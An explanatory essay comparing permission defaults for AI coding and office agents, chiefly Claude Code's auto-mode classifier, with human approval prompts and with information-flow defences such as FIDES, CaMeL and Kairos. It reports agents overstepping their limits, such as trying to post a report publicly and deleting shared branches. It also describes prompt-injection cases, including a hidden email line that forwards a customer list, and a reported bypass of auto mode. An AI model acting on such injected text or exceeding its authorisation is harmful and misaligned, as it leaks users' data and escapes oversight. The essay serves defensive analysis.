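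Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve those too. If five of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, someone who catches all five and approves the rest has an approval rate of 99.5%, only half a percentage point lower than someone who approves everything.

Amazon's replacement for the prompts, "Approve for me", launched on 10 November 2026. It has a language model review any action that the user's rules do not cover. In a week of use inside Amazon, the model approved about 97% of the actions it reviewed, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. The model doesn't get tired or bored, yet it approved about the same share of requests as Kiro's users had. The comparison is rough, since the two groups of actions came from different people and the model may itself have been too lenient.

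The figure for plans is also hard to compare with the one for commands, because people can reject a harmless plan when they want the work done differently. The 39% suggests that many people read plans, but it does not show how many dangerous commands they would miss.

Stronger evidence against the old default is that many users turned off some or all of its prompts, which then could not catch anything. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules in effect allowed anything. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had at some point skipped all checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The checks were off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions, and of 13.4% of sessions in Kiro.

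Users who had already chosen a different starting mode kept it when the default changed, though Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch. Those who had chosen to skip every check therefore still run Claude Code without the classifier unless they switch.

Amazon left Kiro's new "Approve for me" feature off by default, so users who change nothing still get the prompts. The feature works much like auto mode and uses an Anthropic model, but it prompts the user whenever the model cannot decide. After three steps in a row with a blocked action, it goes back to prompting and gives the reason. Amazon charges users for the model's reviews. Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for auto mode's reviews a week before it changed the default, so they save no money by turning auto mode off.

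### The study of 1,053 testers

To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

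The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
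| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These testers would have added very little as a second check. They caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This is the clearest measurement so far of approval fatigue in people who supervise an agent, but Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others in ways besides being more tired.

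But fatigue explains only the smaller part of the failure. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have expected the study's own software to propose something harmful. Whatever the reason, showing them fewer prompts would not have made them good reviewers.

The testers also risked little, since the projects were not their own. Participants in earlier laboratory studies of browser warnings said this sort of setting made them more willing to click. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably do better than 13.6%, but would have to do more than six times better to match auto mode. The testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made some more careful than usual.

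The kind of command may have helped the classifier more than the setting did. A planted command presumably has little to do with the user's request, and the classifier's main job is to compare actions with that request. An agent's own mistakes are harder to recognise because they look like steps towards the user's goal. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 such mistakes from its employees' real sessions, and the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. Someone who says "clean up the PR", for example, has not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history.

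### False alarms

The study also gives no false alarm rate, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The best figure comes from the March tests, in which Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. After a wrong block, the agent usually has to make one more attempt, but the session continues.

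Anthropic could have used only the stricter, quick first stage of its classifier, which missed 6.6% of the 52 real overeager actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic let through a larger share of dangerous actions in exchange for far fewer interruptions. Microsoft made a similar tradeoff with macros for years, but unlike Microsoft, Anthropic published its error rates.

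Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May contained at least one block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier was useful. The figure shows that the classifier was active, but not how useful it was, because we don't know how many of the blocks were correct.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real manually approved sessions with real auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database counted as a 7. The agent did something rated 7 or higher without an explicit request in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

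These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged. If they flagged, for example, 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the flagged cases of serious harm would amount to 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the result. Nothing in the article suggests that the flagging rates differed this much, but auto mode encourages longer sessions, which give a safety system more to flag.

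Users also chose their own mode in those months. Anthropic was advising them to review high-stakes work by hand, and those who did may have been working on the systems where mistakes are most serious. This could explain some of the difference between 6.3% and 2.4%.

Anthropic's examples from its own staff are more concrete, though Anthropic selected them. In one case, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. In another, the classifier stopped commands that would have taken down hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, while they were running training jobs.

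### Prompt injection

An attacker may also try to take control of the agent. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

This is a good result for the Claude models, but it is weak evidence of how well auto mode works. Even with all permission checks off, attacks on these models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, show more clearly what an automated check can add. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's auto-review, a reduction of more than two thirds. OpenAI had released a newer version of auto-review by the time Anthropic published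 the comparison.

A fixed set of 72 scenarios cannot represent an attacker who keeps trying new ones. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode with Opus 5 less than two weeks after it became the default. One method worked in three of five runs, and two versions of another worked in three and four of five. Rehberger cautioned that these samples were too small to estimate a general success rate, but they show that attacks could succeed even though none of the 720 attempts in the test had.

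Anthropic has improved the classifier in response to outside attacks before. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

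### The dangerous actions that get through

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he objects that it failed to stop 11% of the dangerous commands in the study of testers, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

An 11% miss rate matters more when an agent proposes many dangerous commands. If each of ten has an 11% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 69%. Auto mode also lets agents do more work unattended. Vorwerck quotes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who usually has three or four sessions running at once. In the study, testers approved 910 dangerous commands and auto mode allowed 116, so an agent in auto mode would have to propose nearly eight times as many for the same number to get through. Few users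 probably increase their use that much, but an attacker can try to beat the average rate by looking for the kinds of command that the classifier misses.

In Willison's example, a software package from a stranger comes with instructions for running its tests, and one step downloads and runs a second package that steals data. The command looks routine, and the classifier has not checked the code that does the harm. Willison could not see how any version of auto mode would prevent this.

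Wu, Chen and colleagues at Singapore Management University tested this weakness in *Shall We Approve?* (2026). They point out that the same command to delete build files and recompile a project can remove temporary files in one project and the source code in another, so a reviewer who reads only the command cannot tell which will happen. They ran auto mode on two sets of tasks. One covered many kinds of harm, and in the other a tool the user asked for secretly deleted or overwrote a file. They compared auto mode with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox first, shows a model what changed and undoes the command if the model objects.

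| Result | No approval step | Auto mode | Caper in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tasks that ended in harm | 19.7% | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| General tasks completed safely | 57.4% | 44.0% | 45.5% |
| Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | 71.6% | 62.7% | 6.9% |
| Hidden-harm tasks completed safely | 17.6% | 7.8% | 40.2% |

Auto mode prevented little of the hidden harm and wrongly blocked 3.9% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless, about ten times the rate in Anthropic's own test. Wu and colleagues used another company's model as the agent and another as the classifier, so these figures do not describe the product as most people use it. The runs without approval also used different agent software. The comparison between auto mode and Caper is fairer because both ran inside Claude Code with the same two models, although Caper is the researchers' own invention.

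An earlier study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested auto mode in April with 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the limits were not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier does not review. Among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues made the requests ambiguous on purpose, so the rates are a warning for people who give an agent vague instructions and leave it running, but they would be much too high as estimates for ordinary work.

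Willison prefers to limit what an agent can reach, so that a successful attacker gets no valuable data or tools. Claude Code offers an optional sandbox for this, which users can combine with auto mode. Anthropic found that a sandbox takes more effort to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability.

### Keeping manual review for some work

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An average over 1,053 testers does not describe an expert who reads each command and knows what it will do to a particular database.

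Several of the customers who praise auto mode in Vorwerck's article make similar exceptions. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, turns it off when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Zhou uses it for all coding but turns it off when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of the healthcare technology company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. Anthropic chose these customers for publicity, which makes their praise weaker evidence than their exceptions.

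Unlike under the old default, the person in these arrangements answers only a few prompts and has decided beforehand which ones matter. The decline from 17% to 5% in the study suggests that fewer prompts would help. Even the starting 17% was low, which suggests that it also matters who is reviewing. Kunsman chooses which work to check and is an expert in it, which was probably not true of a paid tester in an unfamiliar project.

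### The same default outside programming

The October extension went beyond the evidence. Anthropic says the data in its article cover only Claude Code. It also says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the article has no comparable figures for people who use Claude to handle email, documents or websites.

An automated check's mistakes are fairly easy to undo in programming because developers usually keep earlier versions of their files, which is why Anthropic lets Claude Code edit project files without review. Nobody can take back an email once the recipient has read it. But people without technical training may judge prompts even less well than the testers did, which would strengthen the case for a classifier. It is hard to know which difference matters more without a test on such users.

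In the browser, Anthropic combines the automated check with other limits. The check is the default in Claude in Chrome, which works on websites for the user, when the side panel runs as a session of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude must still get explicit permission in every mode before it enters potentially sensitive information on a website or grants an authorisation. It may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete files or messages at all. In the August 2025 test version, Claude could make a purchase if the user agreed, so Anthropic has tightened some defaults while removing prompts elsewhere.

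The guide advises users to stay close, or consider returning to manual approval, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. To follow this advice, users must recognise such a task before the agent starts work.

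## Whether the rule for macros can be applied to agents

Auto mode judges each action, whereas Office's 2022 default depended on where a file came from. People could read a stranger's document, but the macros in it did not run. An agent with a rule like Office's could read a stranger's email or web page but could not act on it. Researchers have built several systems that come close to this. In tests, these systems stop nearly every attack, but most also keep the agent from finishing a lot of ordinary work.

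### Instructions and data in one stream

Office stores a document's macros separately from its text, so it can display the text without running the code. An agent's model, as David C explained, receives instructions and data together. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of a bug report that ends with an instruction to post a file of secrets. The model receives all of it as "one continuous string of text".

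With macros, a person read the document and Office ran the code, whereas an agent uses one model to read and to act. The model has to process a stranger's words to summarise them, and the same process produces its next action.

Some researchers have tried to build the missing division between instructions and data into the model itself. An ordinary model converts each token into a list of numbers in the same way, whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a model that rotates the numbers for data by a fixed amount, so that the two differ from the first layer onward. Models built this way separate instructions from data better, even without special safety training. But they still have to learn how to use the difference, so the method makes them less likely to follow instructions hidden in data but doesn't prevent it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a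 promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that nobody knew a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one category of text and not in another. The designs closest to Office's rule are therefore built on the assumption that the model may be fooled, and they restrict what the software around it will carry out.

### One email under three defaults

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a stranger asking about prices, contains a hidden line that tells the agent to forward the firm's customer list to an outside address. The agent writes the summary and is about to forward the list.

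If the default is to ask, the owner sees a prompt with the file name and the address. This prompt is better than most because the owner knows what a customer list is and has more to lose than the paid testers in Anthropic's study. But an owner who has approved 30 harmless forwards that week may approve this one too. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests that such prompts could show where the untrusted text came from and who would gain access to the data.

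A classifier would compare the forward with the owner's request. The owner asked only for a summary, so the classifier should block the action. This is probably an easier case than many of the commands in the study, where Anthropic found that auto mode stopped 89%. The case would be harder if the owner had said "deal with the morning's email", because sending a file to someone who asks about prices might be part of that job. Willison says that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", and an attacker can send many versions of the message until one works.

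The third possible default bars the agent from sending anything once it has read untrusted text. It blocks the forward regardless of the file, the address or the wording of the email, so the attacker gains nothing by rewriting the message.

Now suppose the email is legitimate. An accountant whom the owner hired last week writes to ask for the customer list, and the owner tells the agent to read the message and send what the accountant needs. The agent can learn which file to send, and where to send it, only from the untrusted text, so the rule blocks this request just as it blocked the theft.

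| Default | Hidden instruction; owner asked for a summary | Accountant's request; owner asked the agent to send the file |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Works if the owner reads the prompt | Costs one click |
| Classifier | Probably blocks | Probably allows |
| No sending after untrusted text | Blocks | Blocks; the owner sends the file by hand |

The accountant's case also shows why the rule is attractive. If an impostor sent the message, the owner might well approve the prompt, and the classifier would allow the action because it matched the request, so only the rule would stop it. Microsoft faced the same conflict when it refused to exempt trusted senders, such as accountants, from the macro block.

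### Meta's Rule of Two

A ban on all sending after any untrusted text is stricter than it needs to be. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties and says that an agent working on its own should have at most two of them in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

The agent in the example has all three properties. Meta's illustration is an email assistant that an attacker tries to turn against its user through a spam message, and Meta offers three fixes. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Only the third fix lets the assistant handle a stranger's email in a real inbox. But because the accountant's address is new, a person would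 have to check the draft, which brings back the permission prompt.

That is still better than asking every time, because the owner sees a prompt only when all three properties are present and is less likely to tire of them. Meta concedes that a user may confirm the warning blindly.

Meta counts the properties per session, so an agent that needs all three can start a new session with an empty context. This works only if nothing carries over from the old session. In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) mention attacks that used an agent's memory files to persist across sessions.

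Software can enforce a rule of this kind automatically. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write it as one line of Datalog, a language for database queries:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)`

The rule blocks action *a* if all three conditions hold: it sends something outside, untrusted text influenced it, and it carries secret data. Under two further rules, anything that depends on untrusted text also counts as untrusted, and anything that depends on secret data also counts as secret. The agent could therefore send the stranger a public price list but not the customer list. Palumbo and colleagues tested their system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. The system let through about as few attacks as a stricter design from Microsoft researchers and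 completed substantially more tasks.

The narrower rule may not prevent harm that involves no secret. A message that tricks the owner's contacts into clicking a link may contain nothing confidential, and Melissa spread in much the same way. The rule would stop such a message only if the system counts the address book as secret.

Meta offers the rule only until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, and some people at Anthropic think that point is near. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said Anthropic's August article on auto mode should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta", Willison's name for three properties very similar to the rule's. But Rehberger has since bypassed auto mode, so it seems too early to drop the rule.

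### Labels that follow the data

The stricter design is information-flow control, an older idea from computer security. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents by attaching two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may read the data.

When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label. One untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, a text based on both is open only to the people on both lists:

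{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

Before each tool call, the system checks that untrusted data has not influenced a consequential action, and that everyone who would receive the data being sent is on that data's list of permitted readers. Forwarding the customer list violates both policies.

In its simplest form this has a large drawback. Once the agent reads a stranger's email, the entire conversation becomes untrusted, so the agent can take no consequential action for the rest of the session. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, avoids this by storing the email's text in a variable and giving the main model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and writes the summary, which FIDES also stores in a variable. The main model, which has read neither the email nor the summary, can then send the summary to the owner's business partner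 because the decision to send it came from the owner.

Some tasks need an answer before the agent can continue, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no and show that answer to the main model. A yes or no can't contain an instruction, though a stranger could still make the answer wrong. An email can also make the second model write a false or empty summary. The labels limit what the agent does, but they don't ensure that its reports are true.

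The table shows how many AgentDojo tasks an agent based on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Tasks | No rule | Labels and policies, text not hidden | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four groups, the policies cut the share of tasks completed from about 84% to 42%, and hiding the text raised it to 50%. Travel is the exception. Many of its tools were allowed to run on untrusted text, so the policies blocked little, and the model often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so some of the loss should shrink as models improve.

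In the benchmark, 152 attacks succeeded without the policies and none succeeded with them. But Costa and colleagues had labelled a kind of data as untrusted exactly when at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This was a reasonable way to get a clear baseline, but it also meant that no attack could come from a source mislabelled as trusted. An agent in a real office could receive attacks from such sources.

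Many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocked most of these, as its designers intended, so they failed. A better model would not prevent these failures, because the user does want the agent to follow the file's instructions.

In another task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it saw a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' subject lines from the agent because they were untrusted. The agent decided from the amount alone that one transaction was suspicious and changed the password. The agent broke no rule, but it made the decision without the most useful evidence.

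### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), determines the agent's actions before any untrusted text arrives. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, briefly describes the method.

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program and calls the tools.
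3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, such as an address, a quarantined model with no tools extracts it. The interpreter stores the result with tags that record its sources and permitted readers.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy.

When a user asks for a summary of the morning's email, the program fetches the messages, summarises them and shows the result. It has no step that forwards a file, and nothing in an email can add one.

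In the accountant example, the tags help catch a changed address. Willison proposed a similar pair of models in 2023, but without tags. The DeepMind researchers found that a hidden instruction could not add a step in that design, but it could change the address that the quarantined model extracted, which would send the requested file to the wrong person. CaMeL's interpreter tracks the address as coming from an email, so the system can prompt the owner if the address isn't on a trusted list. CaMeL therefore also keeps the permission prompt, but for a specific reason that can be checked.

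*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of AgentDojo's 629 attack cases succeeded against CaMeL's released code, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 normal tasks. SecureClaw, a rival system, completed 59. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) implies a similar completion rate for CaMeL, between 22% and 38% depending on the model. Its own system, PACT, checks each field of an action separately, so that untrusted text may fill the body of a message but not the recipient line. PACT's completion rate was 8 to 16 percentage points higher than CaMeL's, and it stopped every attack on the same three models. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were only 27 attack tasks, and on two of the models an agent with no defence resisted 24 or 25 of them.

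*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which adapts CaMeL's design for several agents working together, calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest. Part of the disagreement with higher estimates may come from whether CaMeL's policy checks were turned on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning them on halves the number of banking tasks CaMeL completes. Results measured without the checks therefore describe a more useful but less safe system.

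A plan written in advance suits some jobs much better than others. An agent that clicks through websites cannot know beforehand what each page will look like, so its plan must cover many possibilities. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the strongest models kept up to 57% of their usual performance under this design when they had five attempts at each task. The experiments also revealed a new kind of attack, in which a malicious page could feed the quarantined model false data to steer the agent onto whichever planned branch suited the attacker, although the page could not add steps to the plan.

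Users, or someone acting for them, also have to write the policies. The DeepMind researchers list this among CaMeL's limitations, along with fatigue from approving exceptions. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits he has trouble thinking such policies through.

### Holding an action until there is more evidence

All these systems have to decide whether to allow an action when the agent proposes it, but Kairos, from October 2026, can decide later. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, an online guide tells an agent setting up a software project to install a small script that runs every time someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts. Kairos writes this one to a temporary copy and lets the agent carry on. When the agent saves a version, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. A fixed rule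 blocks the transfer, and a reviewing model, which now has the evidence, discards the script.

On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of normal tasks with Kairos and 82.7% with no defence. Hempel and colleagues also tested a strict version that refused everything its rules could not clear. This version stopped about the same share of attacks, but the agent completed only 42.7% of normal tasks.

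The strict version, which is close to what Office does, made the agent about half as useful. Using fixed rules for the clear cases and a model's judgement for the rest recovered nearly all of that usefulness, with no measurable loss of security. The inventors ran this test themselves, but they included an attacker who rewrote the injections to defeat Kairos, which most benchmarks don't do. The reviewing model also reads untrusted text, so an attacker can try to fool it too.

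Waiting would help less with the customer list, because forwarding the file is itself the harm. The script's purpose, by contrast, became clear when it ran. Kairos could hold the email back, but the reviewing model would then have little more information than auto mode's classifier has.

### What has reached products

The closest thing to a strict rule in a consumer product is an optional ChatGPT setting. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes how the setting limits the ways data could get out. The setting restricts browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off agent mode and deep research. On personal accounts, it also blocks actions in connected apps that conflict with its protections. According to Willison's *OpenAI Help* (2026), the setting began reaching personal accounts, including free ones, in June 2026.

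Lockdown Mode removes most of the agent's means of sending data from the start, whether or not the agent has read anything untrusted. An owner who turned it on would be protected from having the customer list forwarded, but the agent could do very little. OpenAI says the mode is not intended for everyone. A user can switch it off for a single chat, and it does not affect network access in Codex.

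Chrome's agent borrows more loosely from CaMeL. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model that approves or vetoes each action and receives only a description of the action, not the web page. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the main model reads the page, so a hidden instruction can still reach it. Chrome also limits the agent to websites relevant to the task. The full design separates sites the agent may only read from sites where it may also click and type, but the first version tracked only the second group. One rule requires no judgement. The agent can open a web address that the model has composed only if the address is already publicly known, because a made-up address could carry private data to an attacker.

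Microsoft has built FIDES into a developer toolkit as an experimental feature that is off by default. GitHub's command-line agent has a partial version, which is also experimental and off by default. The toolkit treats any tool that the developer forgets to label as trusted and public. In 2022, attackers exploited a similar gap in how Office handled files without the Mark of the Web. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer but would interrupt more work until someone had labelled everything.

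The labels are fairly crude. GitHub's server marks everything from a public project as untrusted and everything from a private one as trusted. If an employee pasted a customer's email into a private project, the server would presumably mark it as trusted even though an outsider wrote it.

### Acting is what an agent is for

As Dormann and Ducklin argued, few Office users needed macros, so nearly everyone could still do what they needed to in Office after macros were blocked. An agent that can read but not act is a chatbot, so blocking its actions would remove the reason to use one.

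This objection is strong against a ban on actions but weaker against a rule about sources. An agent has to act for its user, but that doesn't require letting a stranger choose the action. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right steps depended on what the agent read. The steps did depend on it in only 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks. For the rest, the agent could in principle decide what to do from the user's request alone.

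In banking and Slack, however, the share was over 40%. The tasks are invented, and nobody seems to have published the same count for real users. The dependent tasks include paying a bill according to the instructions in it and answering a request, chores that people would very much like to hand over. When Office blocks a macro, the user can usually still read the document, but a user whose agent refuses to pay a bill has to pay it themselves.

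### Harm without an attacker

Office's rule is based on the assumption that danger comes from outside. An agent can cause damage even when everyone involved is honest, as when Claude deleted branches on a shared server after a vague request to clean up. Every piece of text in that case could have carried a trusted label, and a rule based on sources would have allowed the deletion. Hempel and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that recent incidents showed agents compromising infrastructure far outside their task. Meta says the Rule of Two does not cover an agent's mistakes.

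Labels do catch one important kind of accident. In an example from Microsoft, a user named Alex asks an agent to answer some email. Priya has sent Alex the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written to ask about them. Even with no attacker involved, a helpful agent might well include the figures in its reply to Marco. Each message's label lists who may read it, and only Alex is on both lists, so once the agent has read both messages, the system stops the reply.

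That works because the accident is a leak. A list of readers cannot show that a user meant the branches on their own computer and not those on the server. An agent still needs a classifier, a prompt, or a way to undo the damage for mistakes like this. It has to work out what its user meant, a problem macros rarely raised because they did what their authors had written.

### Defaults that change overnight

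The Outlook update of 2000 at first reached only people who downloaded it, but the maker of an online agent can change the default for everyone at once. Parker lists automatic updates among Chrome's defences for this reason. A trick that works on online agents may therefore stop working much sooner than malicious macro documents did.

A company can loosen a default just as fast. When Anthropic replaced the prompts with auto mode, there was hardly any evidence from outside the company.

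Remote updates arguably don't set agents apart, since by 2022 Microsoft could change Office remotely too. The macro block was delayed until then because so much work depended on macros, and fast updates don't reduce that dependence. Judging by the rules that Claude Code's users wrote to avoid permission prompts, work is quickly coming to depend on agents in the same way.

An administrator who disliked the Outlook update could refuse to install it, but people who use an agent in the cloud cannot keep an older version. If the agent's maker loosens a default, they can keep the stricter behaviour only if the maker still offers it as a setting.
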